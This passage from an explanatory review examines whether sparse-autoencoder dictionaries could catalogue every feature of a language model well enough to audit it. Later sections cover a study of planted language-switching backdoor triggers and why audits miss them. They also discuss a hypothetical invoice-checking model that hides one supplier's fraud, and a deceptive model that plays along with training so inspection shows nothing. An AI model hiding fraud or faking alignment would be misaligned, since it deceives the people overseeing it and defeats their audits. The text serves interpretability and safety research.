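An SAE starts training from random weights, set by a number called the seed. If training reliably found the one correct dictionary, the seed would not matter. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their seeds. SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on one sublayer of Meta's open model Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their latents across seeds. Such disagreement appeared in three models and with several SAE designs. ReLU SAEs with a sparsity penalty agreed more across seeds than TopK SAEs, even at the same level of sparsity.

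Leask and colleagues found much higher agreement between GPT-2 dictionaries of the same size. 94% of the latents in one had a counterpart in the other with a cosine similarity above 0.7. They used a smaller model and SAEs with a sparsity penalty, which may account for some of the difference. At that rate, a dictionary of 98,304 latents would still have about 6,000 without a counterpart.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each latent was to have a similar counterpart in an independently trained SAE. The stable latents carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict text. The unstable ones had little effect individually and responded mostly to rare surface patterns.

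Many of the unstable latents still reflected something real. Some features may fill a plane or a larger subspace instead of a single line. In synthetic data with such features, SAEs trained with different seeds found the same subspace but divided it into different latents. Two dictionaries can therefore have different entries while describing much the same structure.

This is reassuring for someone who wants to know what a model does on typical text, but less so for an auditor looking for rare behaviour. If a model misbehaves only after an unusual phrase, the latent for that phrase could well be rare and unstable. The latent's average effect would be small because the phrase almost never occurs, even if its effect were large when the phrase did occur.

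### Identifiability

Statisticians call a model identifiable if enough data would determine its parameters. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) applies this idea to SAEs. It defines an SAE as nearly identifiable if two independent training runs on unlimited data always give almost the same directions and almost the same latent values for each activation. The order of the latents does not matter, and neither does reversing a direction along with the sign of its value.

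The latent values need a separate condition because two SAEs can have the same directions and still describe an activation differently. For example, both could have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). The activation (1.4, 1.4) equals 1.4 times the first direction plus 1.4 times the second, and it also equals the third plus the fourth. Both sums are exact and use two latents, so a TopK SAE with K = 2 has the same reconstruction loss with either. An auditor using one SAE could therefore see the first two latents active, while an auditor using the other sees the last two.

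Nelson and colleagues prove that some dictionaries allow this kind of ambiguity no matter how stable their directions are. They also prove that the ambiguity nearly disappears when the SAE has a low reconstruction error, the latents that occur together are nearly at right angles to each other, and the data contains sufficiently varied combinations of those latents.

They tried three changes to the TopK design to bring SAEs closer to these conditions. The first allows negative latent values, so one latent can represent two opposite directions. The second adds a training term that pushes latents that occur together towards right angles. The third computes the latent values in several steps instead of one. The table shows the agreement between runs on synthetic activations, generated from 4,096 known directions, and on activations from Pythia-160M, a small open language model. Overlap is the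 number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in either.

| Data | SAE | Similarity of directions | Overlap of active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | TopK | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| Synthetic | All three changes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pythia-160M | TopK | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| Pythia-160M | Negative values only | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| Pythia-160M | All three changes | 0.80 | 0.38 |

On the synthetic data, the full method came very close to producing a unique list. On the language model, it was slightly less consistent than the ordinary TopK SAE, and the best version had an overlap of only 0.63. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training fails to find the best solution, because the full method had the lowest reconstruction error.

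A reproducible list could still be wrong. Every training run might produce the same nine combinations of colour and shape, for example, even though the model uses six features, three for colour and three for shape. Nelson and colleagues call identifiability a bare minimum because if two dictionaries disagree about the model's basic units, at least one is mistaken.

### Tests with a known answer

Researchers can check whether an SAE finds the right list of features by generating activations from features they chose themselves. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 features, with about 20 present at a time. They gave four SAE designs the correct dictionary size and the correct number of active latents, two numbers that researchers don't know for real models.

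When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs recovered almost none, even though they accounted for about 67% of the variance. One of these, BatchTopK, limits the number of active latents across a batch of activations rather than in each one, and it found 3 of the 3,200 features.

The researchers then made some features much rarer than others, as in real text. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other designs 7–9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. The SAEs accounted for about 71% of the variance, so an auditor who checked only reconstruction quality could not have told how many features were missing. The features in this test were independent, unlike real ones, but Korznikov and colleagues expect realistic correlations to make recovery harder.

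### Random models and random dictionaries

Real models have no known correct list of features to check a dictionary against, so researchers rely on indirect signs that the dictionary is good, such as labels that predict when its latents are active. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether these signs disappear when a model has learned nothing. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights.

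In many settings, the labels for the random models scored about as well as those for the trained ones. The gap was narrow in the largest models and wider in the smallest. As a further control, Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, which removed any consistent relation between the text and the activations. The label scores then fell to about chance.

A likely explanation is that text is already sparse. A word like "serendipitous" is rare, and even a random network gives it a distinctive activation that an SAE can pick out. The latents from random models mostly responded to one token or a few. In trained models, the latents of later layers were less tied to particular tokens, so the SAEs captured something the models had learned. The label scores did not reflect this difference. A well-labelled latent may describe a pattern in the text that the model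 doesn't use, so good labels alone do not show that a dictionary lists the model's features.

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model, Gemma 2 2B, and made the dictionary random instead. In one version, the SAE's directions stayed fixed at random values and only the rest of the SAE was trained. In another, the directions could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. In a third, the encoder weights, which largely determine when each latent is active, stayed fixed at random values.

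The version with limited movement nearly matched ordinary SAEs on the usual tests. It accounted for 79% of the variance, against 85% for an ordinary SAE of the same design. Its labels correctly predicted whether text would activate a latent in 88% of cases, against 90%. It was also about as good for editing facts, such as making the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language it gives for Parisians.

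These dictionaries could learn a great deal and still remain close to their starting points by this measure, so the result is less damaging than it sounds. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by up to 37 degrees, which can give it a component of 0.6 along something learned. By comparison, two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

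The version with fixed random directions is a cleaner control. It explained only 58% of the variance and was clearly worse than the ordinary SAE at editing facts. But it scored 0.70, the same as the ordinary SAE, at detecting a concept such as a review's sentiment with a single latent. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will match a concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on SAEs.

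### Training methods that reduce splitting and absorption

If the sparsity penalty causes these problems, a different objective might avoid them. A Matryoshka SAE contains several nested dictionaries, each of which must reconstruct the activations by itself. In one set-up, the dictionaries consist of the first 1/32, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2 of the latents, and the full set. The smallest dictionary has too few latents to cover many special cases, so it has to learn general features, which remain when the larger dictionaries add detail.

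In *C2R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that Matryoshka SAEs had the least splitting and absorption of the designs they compared, but the worst reconstructions. They were presenting a rival method, consistency regularisation, which penalises pairs of latents with similar directions. To calculate the penalty, they take the square root of the sum of each latent's squared values over a batch of inputs.

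In the absorption example above, feature 0 is in 25 inputs and feature 1 is in 5 of them. The two separate latents score √25 + √5 = 7.24. With absorption, the general latent scores √20 and the mixed one scores √10, for a total of 7.63. This penalty is therefore higher with absorption, whereas the ordinary sparsity penalty was lower. The method also weights the penalty by the square of the similarity between the two latents' directions, so it doesn't affect latents at right angles.

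On Gemma 2 2B, the penalty reduced splitting and absorption without making the reconstruction worse, but the Matryoshka design reduced them more. The mathematical guarantee requires a condition that Jin and colleagues found was met in 88.1% of 4,555 cases of absorption. They also warn that the penalty may suppress real features that have similar directions.

Both methods make a dictionary more useful to an auditor, because a latent labelled "concealment" is less likely to have hidden gaps, but neither produces a unique list. Researchers also have to choose the sizes of the nested dictionaries and the strength of the new penalty, and different choices would give different lists. Jin and colleagues repeated their main comparison with five seeds and found that the advantage was steady, but two dictionaries can have equally little absorption and still have different entries. Of the methods described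 here, only those of Nelson and colleagues aim directly at a reproducible list, and they have come close to one only on synthetic data.

### Dictionary size as a choice of resolution

Leask and colleagues conclude from their experiments that researchers should try several dictionary sizes and use the one that suits the task. When they tested how well single latents could detect known concepts, the best size varied from one set of texts to another. A researcher may want one latent for San Francisco when studying how a model handles cities, but eleven when studying how it gives directions there.

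Zhang and Wang (2026) argue in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* that the suitable number of latents depends on which concepts researchers want to explain, and in how much detail. If there are too few latents, some concepts will be missing or will have to share a latent, and if there are too many, some latents will be dead or will duplicate others. On this view, there is no correct number of features until researchers choose a level of detail.

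Choosing a level of detail does not ensure good entries. Zhang and Wang examined hundreds of SAEs and found that in some, the latents with the largest share of total activation were harder to interpret and more redundant than the rest. An average over all latents would hide this because these latents are few.

Enumerative safety could work without a unique list. The six-latent and nine-latent dictionaries both cover every coloured shape, so an auditor could use either if they knew nothing was missing. But if dictionaries had converged on the same entries as they grew, that would have been some evidence that the list was nearly complete. Since entries keep splitting and recombining instead, auditors need another way to tell how much is missing.

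## How large would a complete dictionary have to be?

Auditors can partly identify what a dictionary lacks by comparing it with facts that the model can reproduce. Templeton and colleagues did this in 2024 for their Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries. Even the largest dictionary had no latent for many subjects that Sonnet could reproduce facts about, and rarer subjects were more likely to be missing.

### Comparing a dictionary with what the model knows

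The team tested families of related concepts. For each concept, they gave Sonnet a short prompt such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and noted the five most active latents on the last token. Sonnet then wrote a label for each latent, and a human rater decided whether any label singled out the concept. A label about mid-20th century physicists, "especially" Feynman, was just specific enough to count, but one that said "such as" Feynman was not.

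Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them. The dictionary with 34 million latents had latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

That figure may be a little low, because the search covered only the five most active latents, and the latents that most influence an answer are not always very active. In another experiment in the same paper, Sonnet had to name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The latent for California was among the five that most influenced the answer, but ranked only 97th by activity across the prompt.

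A more serious limit for an audit is that auditors must first list the concepts to look for. They can look for boroughs because they know what the boroughs are. They can't use this method to discover that a latent is missing for something they never thought to look up, or for something the model knows but conceals.

### Common concepts get latents first

To find out why some concepts had latents and others did not, Templeton and colleagues studied chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They chose 100–200 concepts of each kind, each with a one-word name that has few other common meanings, and counted how often each name appeared in text similar to the SAE's training data. The counts were imperfect, since a search for "lead" also finds the verb.

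Elements that came up often almost always had a latent, while those that came up rarely or not at all did not have one. The other three categories followed the same pattern, with roughly the same cut-off. In each dictionary, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of alive latents.

| Dictionary | Dead latents | Alive latents | Even chance of a latent at about |
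|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 mention per 1.0 million tokens |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 1 mention per 2.7 million tokens |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | 1 mention per 12 million tokens |

The largest dictionary has 32 times as many latents as the smallest but only about 11 times as many alive ones, and it covers subjects about 11 times rarer. Sonnet and the SAEs were trained on very similar text, so the team could not tell whether Sonnet's training data or the SAEs' affected which subjects got latents. If it was the SAEs' data, researchers could get a missing latent by adding text on its subject, but they would need to know which subject was missing.

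*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) uses a simple model to explain why SAEs learn common features first. Suppose that each appearance of a feature adds 1 to the loss if the feature has no latent, and only a small sparsity penalty if it has one. A latent for a feature that appears once in a thousand tokens then reduces the average loss a million times as much as a latent for one that appears once in a billion. An SAE with $N$ latents therefore minimizes its loss by representing the $N$ most common features and leaving out the rest.

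The cut-off at one over the number of alive latents also makes sense if concepts follow Zipf's law, a common pattern in language. Under this law, the millionth most common item is about ten times rarer than the hundred-thousandth. Templeton and colleagues suggest this connection but call it speculative.

In Michaud and colleagues' model, extra latents may also fail to find new features. Some features may form a continuous shape, such as a circle, instead of a single direction. An SAE can keep lowering its loss by assigning latents to smaller and smaller arcs of the circle. In one simulation, one very common feature of this kind took up most of the dictionary, and 100 million latents found only 3 million features. Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real SAEs behave this way. When they trained SAEs on artificial shapes whose points also varied in strength, the extra latents soon stopped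 helping, so the problem may not arise in practice. If it does, even the number of alive latents overstates how many features a dictionary has found.

### What rare concepts would cost

By the frequency rule, a dictionary needs about a billion alive latents to have an even chance of including one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. That is about 83 times as many alive latents as the largest Sonnet dictionary has.

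The computation needed to train an SAE grows with the number of latents multiplied by the number of training tokens. Templeton and colleagues reason that if a feature must appear a fixed number of times in the training data for an SAE to learn it, the data must grow in proportion to the dictionary. A dictionary 83 times larger would then need 83 times as many training tokens, and the computation would grow by a factor of 83 × 83, or about 6,900. This is an illustration for a single layer, not a forecast, and it depends heavily on how much data a larger dictionary needs.

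Some evidence supports a lower figure. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs on GPT-4 until the loss stopped improving. The number of tokens needed grew only as the number of latents to the power 0.65. At that rate, 83 times as many latents would need about 18 times as many tokens and 1,500 times as much computation. But Gao and colleagues point out that the trend must eventually break, because each latent would be active on fewer and fewer training tokens.

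Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, distinguished the total number of activations an SAE sees from the number of different activations among them. They trained SAEs on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and kept the total fixed while they varied the number of different activations. With the largest total, 1.28 billion, a dictionary of 16,000 latents needed at least 20 million different activations to come close to its best reconstruction, and one of 128,000 latents needed 160 million. The dictionary size and the number of different activations needed both grew eightfold, which supports the assumption that variety must grow in step with the dictionary. The test covers only a small range of dictionary sizes, all far below a billion latents.

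Beyond that point, showing the SAE the same activations again worked nearly as well as using new ones. Repetition cut the storage needed by a factor of 8 to 64, with almost no loss on the usual measures of quality. But those measures can miss rare features, which matter to an auditor. If tokens were independent, a feature that appears once in a billion tokens would have an 85% chance of being absent from a set of 160 million. Koriagin and colleagues note that repetition can't add a feature that is not in the set. Its absence would not visibly change the average reconstruction error, because the feature is so rare.

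Auditors would also have to train extra latents to make up for dead ones. If 65% died, as in the largest Sonnet dictionary, auditors would have to train almost 3 billion to end up with a billion alive. This problem looks easier to fix. Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4, and only 7% were dead. They initialized each latent's encoder weights to equal its direction, and they added a training term that used dead latents to help reconstruct what the active ones had missed. Their dictionary had about 15 million live latents, more than the Sonnet dictionary, which was about twice as large in total.

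The test for dead latents, which uses a sample of 10 million tokens, would have to change for very large dictionaries. A working latent for something that appears once in a billion tokens would stay off in about 99 of 100 such samples and be counted as dead.

Templeton and colleagues did not believe they had found nearly all the features in even the one layer of Sonnet they studied, and they thought it quite likely that they were short by orders of magnitude. They expected that finding every feature in every layer would take much more computation than training the model had. They called this untenable and said the field needed far more efficient algorithms. They also doubted whether "all the features" was the right way to think about the problem.

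### Scaling laws

Researchers have also approached the question of size through reconstruction error. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts the error from quantities such as the number of latents. Gao and colleagues fitted one to SAEs for GPT-4 with different numbers of latents and different numbers active at a time. With 32 latents active per token, their formula reduces to

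$$\text{error} = A\, n^{-0.163} + B$$

where $n$ is the number of latents, and $A$ and $B$ are constants. $B$ is a floor, which *The Geometric Wall* (2026) describes as the variance that no dictionary can capture at a given level of sparsity. The rest of the error falls as the dictionary grows, but slowly. Each doubling of $n$ lowers it by about 11%, so halving it takes around 70 times as many latents. Starting from 16 million, that would mean more than a billion.

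The rate is similar for cross-layer transcoders, a newer tool that describes the computation in many layers together. In *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), each doubling of the dictionary between about 8,000 and 33,000 latents lowered the unexplained variance by about 11%.

The smooth curves help researchers plan a training run, but they don't show how close a dictionary is to being complete. Gao and colleagues caution against comparing the errors of dictionaries of different sizes, because a larger dictionary can reach a low error more easily. In the extreme case, a dictionary with a separate latent for every activation would have no error but would be useless as a list.

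Larger models also need larger dictionaries to reach the same error. Gao and colleagues found this when they trained SAEs on models of increasing size, all with GPT-4's architecture and training set-up, and held the number of active latents at 32. The larger models' error also fell more slowly as the dictionary grew, so the difference between the dictionary sizes that small and large models need widens as auditors ask for more accuracy. A dictionary large enough for GPT-4 would probably be too small for a larger successor.

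OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), a summary of this work for general readers, says that a full map of the concepts in a leading model may need "billions or trillions of features". It gives no calculation for this range, which spans a factor of a thousand or more.

### The dark matter of neural networks

Chris Olah made a rough estimate in a short note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). He started from a dictionary with about 13 million working latents, including some for San Francisco neighbourhoods. But Claude could also answer questions about the city's small coffee shops and about which streets cross. Olah supposed that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such shops, streets and parks. If each had its own feature, the model would have at least a hundred times as many features as the dictionary had found, or more than a billion.

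Features for individual people pose the same problem. Claude knew who Olah was, but the team was clearly a long way from finding a latent for him. Olah also thought a model might have features that each serve to recall one memorised piece of text. These could be numerous and very rare.

He called such features a possible "dark matter" of neural networks, by analogy with matter that astronomers can detect only through its influence. Dictionary learning finds the most common features first and rarer ones as it improves. The great majority of features might be rare, and those below a certain frequency might be impossible to find without a breakthrough.

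The estimate is informal, and Anthropic asked readers to treat the notes in that collection like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. The estimate's weakest step is the assumption that each thing a model knows about has its own feature. If Claude represents a coffee shop by combining features for coffee, a street and a neighbourhood, it could learn about another shop without needing a new feature.

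Rare features still matter to an auditor looking for rare misbehaviour, although Olah remarked that they matter less because they are uncommon. By the frequency rule, we can expect a dictionary of modest size to have latents for deception, which is a common subject in text. But a specific trigger for deception, such as the name of one supplier, could easily appear less than once in 12 million tokens.

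### Larger releases since 2024

Two major releases since then have covered more models and layers, but with smaller dictionaries than those for Sonnet and GPT-4. *Gemma Scope 2* (Google DeepMind, December 2025) covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models. Most of its SAEs have about 16,000 or 256,000 latents. At four layers of each model, it also includes SAEs with about a million latents, trained on the running total that each layer adds its output to.

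In the announcement, "full coverage at scale" refers to all the models and layers in the family, not all the features. McDougall and colleagues say that measuring how much SAEs miss, and how much this matters in practice, is an open problem.

The suite's main technical advance is to reduce the computation needed for tools that span several layers. In a simple implementation, this computation grows with the square of the number of layers, because latents in each layer can contribute to every later layer. McDougall and colleagues used code that skips inactive latents, so the computation grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers. They also saved time by building these tools from SAEs they had already trained on single layers. These methods make it more practical to follow a feature through a model, but they do not by themselves reveal rarer features.

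He, Wang and colleagues (2026) made a similar choice for Alibaba's Qwen3 models in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*. The millions of features come from many dictionaries, each with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents. They trained SAEs at three places in every layer for two of the three models.

When He and colleagues replaced the outputs of the attention layers with reconstructions, the model's performance held up less consistently with dictionaries of 65,000 latents than with dictionaries of 16,000, at the same number of active latents. They suspect that feature splitting and absorption are the cause.

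### Cheaper training

The compute estimates assume that SAEs keep roughly their present design. Templeton et al. and Gao et al. both suggest a mixture of experts, which splits the SAE's latents into many smaller groups and sends each activation to only a few of them. The dictionary could then grow much larger without a matching increase in compute per token. Templeton et al. also hoped to learn rare features from fewer examples by using information on how activations affect the model's output.

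Reducing the computation per token would not remove the need for data. Gao and colleagues trained their 16-million-latent dictionary on 40 billion tokens, in which a subject that appears once in a billion tokens comes up about 40 times. If an SAE needed a thousand examples to learn a subject that rare, researchers would have to process a trillion tokens of ordinary text. They could collect text about the subject instead, but only if they already suspected that it mattered, and a complete list was supposed to reveal dangers that nobody suspected. Olah thought that methods orders of magnitude more efficient were not impossible, but very uncertain.

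### Reviewing a billion entries

Even if training were free, people could not read the whole dictionary. Reviewing a billion latents at one minute each would take one person more than 8,000 years of full-time work.

Automated labelling does much of this work, and one finding suggests that it may work well for rare latents. When McDougall and colleagues tested their automatic labels, the labels for latents that were active less often did somewhat better.

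Gao and colleagues expect that as dictionaries grow and latents become more specific, it will be a worse problem that overly broad labels can still score well. In earlier work, OpenAI researchers had found a latent-like unit that responded to the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A label that covered every use of "stop" still scored well, because the scoring gave too little weight to false alarms. In a very long list, many labels could be too broad in this way, and an auditor would miss the detail that made an entry important.

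Olah placed more hope in structure among the features. Vision models have families of features that differ only in some variable, such as the angle of a line or the colour of an object, and the connections between these features follow the same pattern. Language models seem to have at least some families too, such as features for a given word in a given language. With 20,000 words and 50 languages, that family could have a million entries, but an auditor who understood the pattern would not need to read them one by one. Olah compared this to a large database, which people can understand because it is organised.

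Most of his examples come from vision models, and he says that superposition has made such structure much harder to find in language models. Families also help most when their members behave alike. In the invoice example, the model might have thousands of features for companies, all connected in much the same way except for the supplier whose fraud it conceals. Auditors who read a sample of the family would probably miss the exception. Software could compare every member with the general pattern and flag any that differ, but it would catch the supplier only if the dictionary had a latent for it. Families therefore reduce how much auditors have to read, but researchers still have to train just as many latents.

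### Concepts without a latent of their own

A dictionary may also contain information about a concept that has no latent of its own. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which could be identified by two latents together, one for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York state. The 40% of boroughs without a latent may therefore be represented by combinations of latents, and a complete description of the model might need far fewer than a billion latents. In the previous section's example of objects with five attributes, 50 latents were enough to describe 100,000 combinations.

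An auditor would then have to study combinations of dictionary entries rather than individual entries, working out which combinations the model treats as a unit and what it does with them. The 12 million alive latents in the largest Sonnet dictionary form about 72 trillion pairs, and some concepts would take three or more latents to express.

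## What would stay out of the catalogue however large it grew?

Training a large enough dictionary on enough text would add features that are merely rare to the catalogue. At any size, the catalogue would still omit situations that the text does not contain and facts about the model that do not take the form of a direction with its own meaning.

### Conditions that the training text lacks

A latent for a feature that never appears in the training text doesn't lower an SAE's loss, so training will not produce one whether the dictionary has a million entries or a trillion.

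The choice of training text matters even for features that are not completely absent. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, trained two SAEs on the same layer of a small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. Each had 32,768 latents and learned from 400 million tokens, but one used web text and the other chatbot conversations. The researchers then looked for a direction they already knew was involved in refusing harmful requests, which they had found by subtracting the model's average activation on harmless instructions from its average on harmful ones.

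The web-text dictionary needed more than 32 latents to rebuild this direction better than a single latent from the chat dictionary did. The three most important latents in the chat dictionary all responded to the end of a request, two when it was harmful and one when it was harmless. In the web-text dictionary, one of the top three responded mostly to the end of a chatbot's answer and another to line breaks, often in text about chemistry.

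The usual measure of quality, the share of variance explained, barely reflected this. On chat data, the web-text SAE explained 75% of the variance and the chat SAE 81%. The training text also mattered more than the model. An SAE trained on chats with activations from Qwen before its chat training reconstructed the refusal direction better than one trained on web text with activations from the finished chatbot.

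Kissane and colleagues studied one small model and trained one SAE on each dataset. They suspect that harmful instructions are so rare in web text that a dictionary of this size has no room for a latent representing them. If so, a much larger dictionary might have captured the refusal direction without any chat data.

Dictionaries sometimes work on material unlike their training text. The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries were trained without images or conversations in Claude's own format, yet Templeton and colleagues found latents that responded to both. This can happen when a model represents new material with directions it also uses for familiar text.

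An auditor can't count on a dictionary to generalize to new kinds of input. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* examined latents in Gemma 2 dictionaries that indicate whether a question can be answered, and found that they transferred inconsistently to other kinds of questions. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) cites earlier work in which dictionaries trained on passages of one length failed on longer passages.

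### A backdoor that the dictionary never saw

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model behave differently when a chosen trigger appears in its input. Researchers can install one deliberately and train SAEs on text with and without the trigger. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues did this in *LLM Forensics* (2026) with Gaperon, a family of English and French language models with harmless backdoors. Three mock-Latin words at the end of an English prompt make the model continue in French, and another three make it continue in German.

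They trained SAEs on 4 billion tokens of text, with triggered examples making up about 1%, about 0.02%, or none of it. Then they searched each dictionary for the latent that best distinguished triggered prompts from other text, including ordinary translation requests. The table gives the best F1 score from many training runs on the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Triggered share of SAE training text | French, layer 15 | German, layer 15 | French, layer 26 |
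|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.17 |
| About 0.02% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| About 1% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 |

At layer 15, an SAE trained without the trigger still had a latent that detected it fairly well. The likely reason is that the triggers take over parts that the models already use to choose a language, as earlier work on the same models found, and an SAE can learn about those parts from ordinary French and German text. When the researchers amplified one latent from a dictionary trained without triggers, the model switched to French on 91% of ordinary English prompts. Amplifying another made it switch to German on 93%.

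But these dictionaries had lost the connection between the trigger and the switch. When the SAE's reconstructions replaced the model's activations, prompts with the trigger produced French only 16% of the time and never produced German. Some of the SAEs trained on plenty of triggers preserved the switch to French in 82% of cases and to German in 92%. At layer 26, SAEs trained without triggers also preserved much of the effect, perhaps because by then the model has partly turned the trigger into an ordinary choice of language.

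Antoun and colleagues conclude that researchers still need examples of the trigger to identify the route from trigger to behaviour. In their own test, the SAEs were trained without the trigger, but the researchers used triggered prompts to pick out the best latents. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger could not do that. Among tens of thousands of latents, the auditor would find one for writing French, as anyone would expect in a bilingual model.

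The invoice checker could look much the same. It probably has latents for leaving things out of a summary, since it must often do so for good reasons. The auditors need to find the link from one supplier's name to those latents, but that link might never be active in their text.

### Circles and other shapes

The catalogue also assumes that each feature is a single direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels et al., 2024) describes features that need at least two dimensions. Engels and colleagues used SAEs to search GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and found that the days of the week lie around one circle and the months of the year around another. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles for sums such as finding the day two days after Saturday.

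If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle, neighbouring days are about 51 degrees apart, so moving two days ahead, such as from Saturday to Monday, means turning by about 103 degrees. An auditor could have a dictionary with one correctly labelled latent for each day and still miss how the model adds days, because the order of the days lies in the angles between the seven directions rather than in any single direction.

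Chris Olah, in another note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, argues that such features require only a modest change of theory. He separates the claim that every feature has a single dimension from the claim that features add together and grow stronger by scaling. The linear representation hypothesis had combined the two. He considers the second much more important, and a circular feature can satisfy it. Each point on the circle has its own direction, so a probe for "Tuesday" still works.

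A list of directions describes a circle poorly, however, because the circle contains infinitely many directions and none of them is special. Auditors could instead make one entry for the whole circle and describe how position on it corresponds to the day. This catalogue would differ from the one an ordinary SAE produces, but it could still be finite.

Even the weekday circle may be closer to seven separate features. Olah suggested that if a model placed "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that would be some evidence of a continuous shape. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) looked for these in-between positions using short passages of web text, each ending in a weekday. The researchers replaced the last word with each of the other six days and subtracted the average of the seven activations to separate the effect of the day from that of the passage.

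They found that the preceding text mostly shifts all seven days together rather than systematically turning one day towards the next. This is in tension with the report by Engels and colleagues that the circles respect a continuous notion of time. For everyday text, though, a list of seven directions may leave out less than the circle first suggested. This gap looks the easiest to repair of all those considered here.

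### Features that several layers share

A model's training rewards good predictions, usually regardless of which layer contributes what. Templeton and colleagues therefore expect many features in large models to be in what they call cross-layer superposition, where several layers each supply part of a feature.

Suppose three layers add 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 to a feature's strength, for a total of 1. An SAE for the first layer's output receives only the 0.4. With an encoder offset of −0.4, as in the toy example earlier, the latent's value is zero and the feature seems absent. SAEs for the other two layers also miss the feature, because their shares are smaller. All three dictionaries could grow without limit and still not show the feature.

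Templeton and colleagues partly avoided this by studying the running total to which each layer adds its output. In that total, the latent would have a value of 0.6 after the third layer. But at any point, the total lacks what later layers will add. The team called the problem very fundamental and said they did not know how to solve it.

The Gaperon backdoor's mechanism spans several layers, so examining one layer can't reveal it. Early attention layers combine the trigger words, middle layers carry the signal forward, and the final layer turns it into French words. Antoun and colleagues found that the best latent for the French trigger after the last layer was active on 95% of triggered prompts, but only 19% of its activity came from those prompts. It mostly indicated that the model was about to write French. Switching off the latents selected after the last layer did not stop the backdoor.

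### Knowledge that nothing in the system represents

Dictionaries for every layer would still list only what the model represents, and a system can behave in ways it doesn't represent. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the example of a chess program. The designer of a rival program complained that it "thinks it should get its queen out early". The description was useful because opponents could count on chasing the queen around the board, but Dennett pointed out that nothing in the program amounted to a rule to bring the queen out early.

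*Inexplicit Information* (Cummins, 1986) uses a hypothetical chess program to explain how this could happen. The program considers its pieces in order of value, lowest first, and moves on to a higher piece only if it finds no good move with the lower ones. This order should delay use of the queen, but the program scores moves largely by how aggressive they are, which suits the middle of the game. Early on, few moves by lesser pieces score well, so the program repeatedly goes on to consider the queen. An inspector who listed everything the program represents would find pieces, positions and scores, but no preference for using the queen.

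The habit may come partly from how the program's opponents play. In another of Cummins's versions, the program uses weak tactics for controlling the centre of the board, and good opponents exploit them in similar ways each time, until only the queen can protect the program's knights.

Lewis Smith uses Dennett's idea of tacit representation to argue against the strong feature hypothesis. His example is AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing system, which chooses moves partly by searching through possible continuations. If it chooses one move because positions 200 moves deep turn out better on average, there may be no part of the system that represents that reason. Some part must eventually register the choice, but an observer can already see the choice on the board. Smith would be surprised to find a literal search of this kind inside a language model, but he uses AlphaZero as a clear case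 of a system that acts for reasons it does not represent.

Goals can be tacit in the same way. Smith points out that many animals act as if they were trying to maximise their number of descendants, but they have only many separate behaviours that tend to have that effect. A model might likewise act as if it wanted to conceal fraud. Suppose the invoice checker reads long invoices less thoroughly, and one dishonest supplier always sends long ones. The supplier's fraud goes unreported, although the model has no feature for the supplier and no aim of protecting it.

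Few people would call that deception, and the argument is more convincing for simple habits than for elaborate plots. A model that planned against its overseers would presumably have to track what they knew, and it might well have features for this. But a model also needs to track what its readers know to explain things to them clearly. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* asks how a description such as "deceptive" relates to the algorithm a model runs, and argues that researchers will probably have to answer this before they can use interpretability against strategic deception. Without an answer, auditors wouldn't know which entries to look for, or whether to look for entries at all.

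### What stays inactive during the audit

The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger argued in *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022) that a model could represent deception explicitly and still show no sign of it when inspected. He calls a model deceptive if it appears aligned because it is deliberately playing along with its training.

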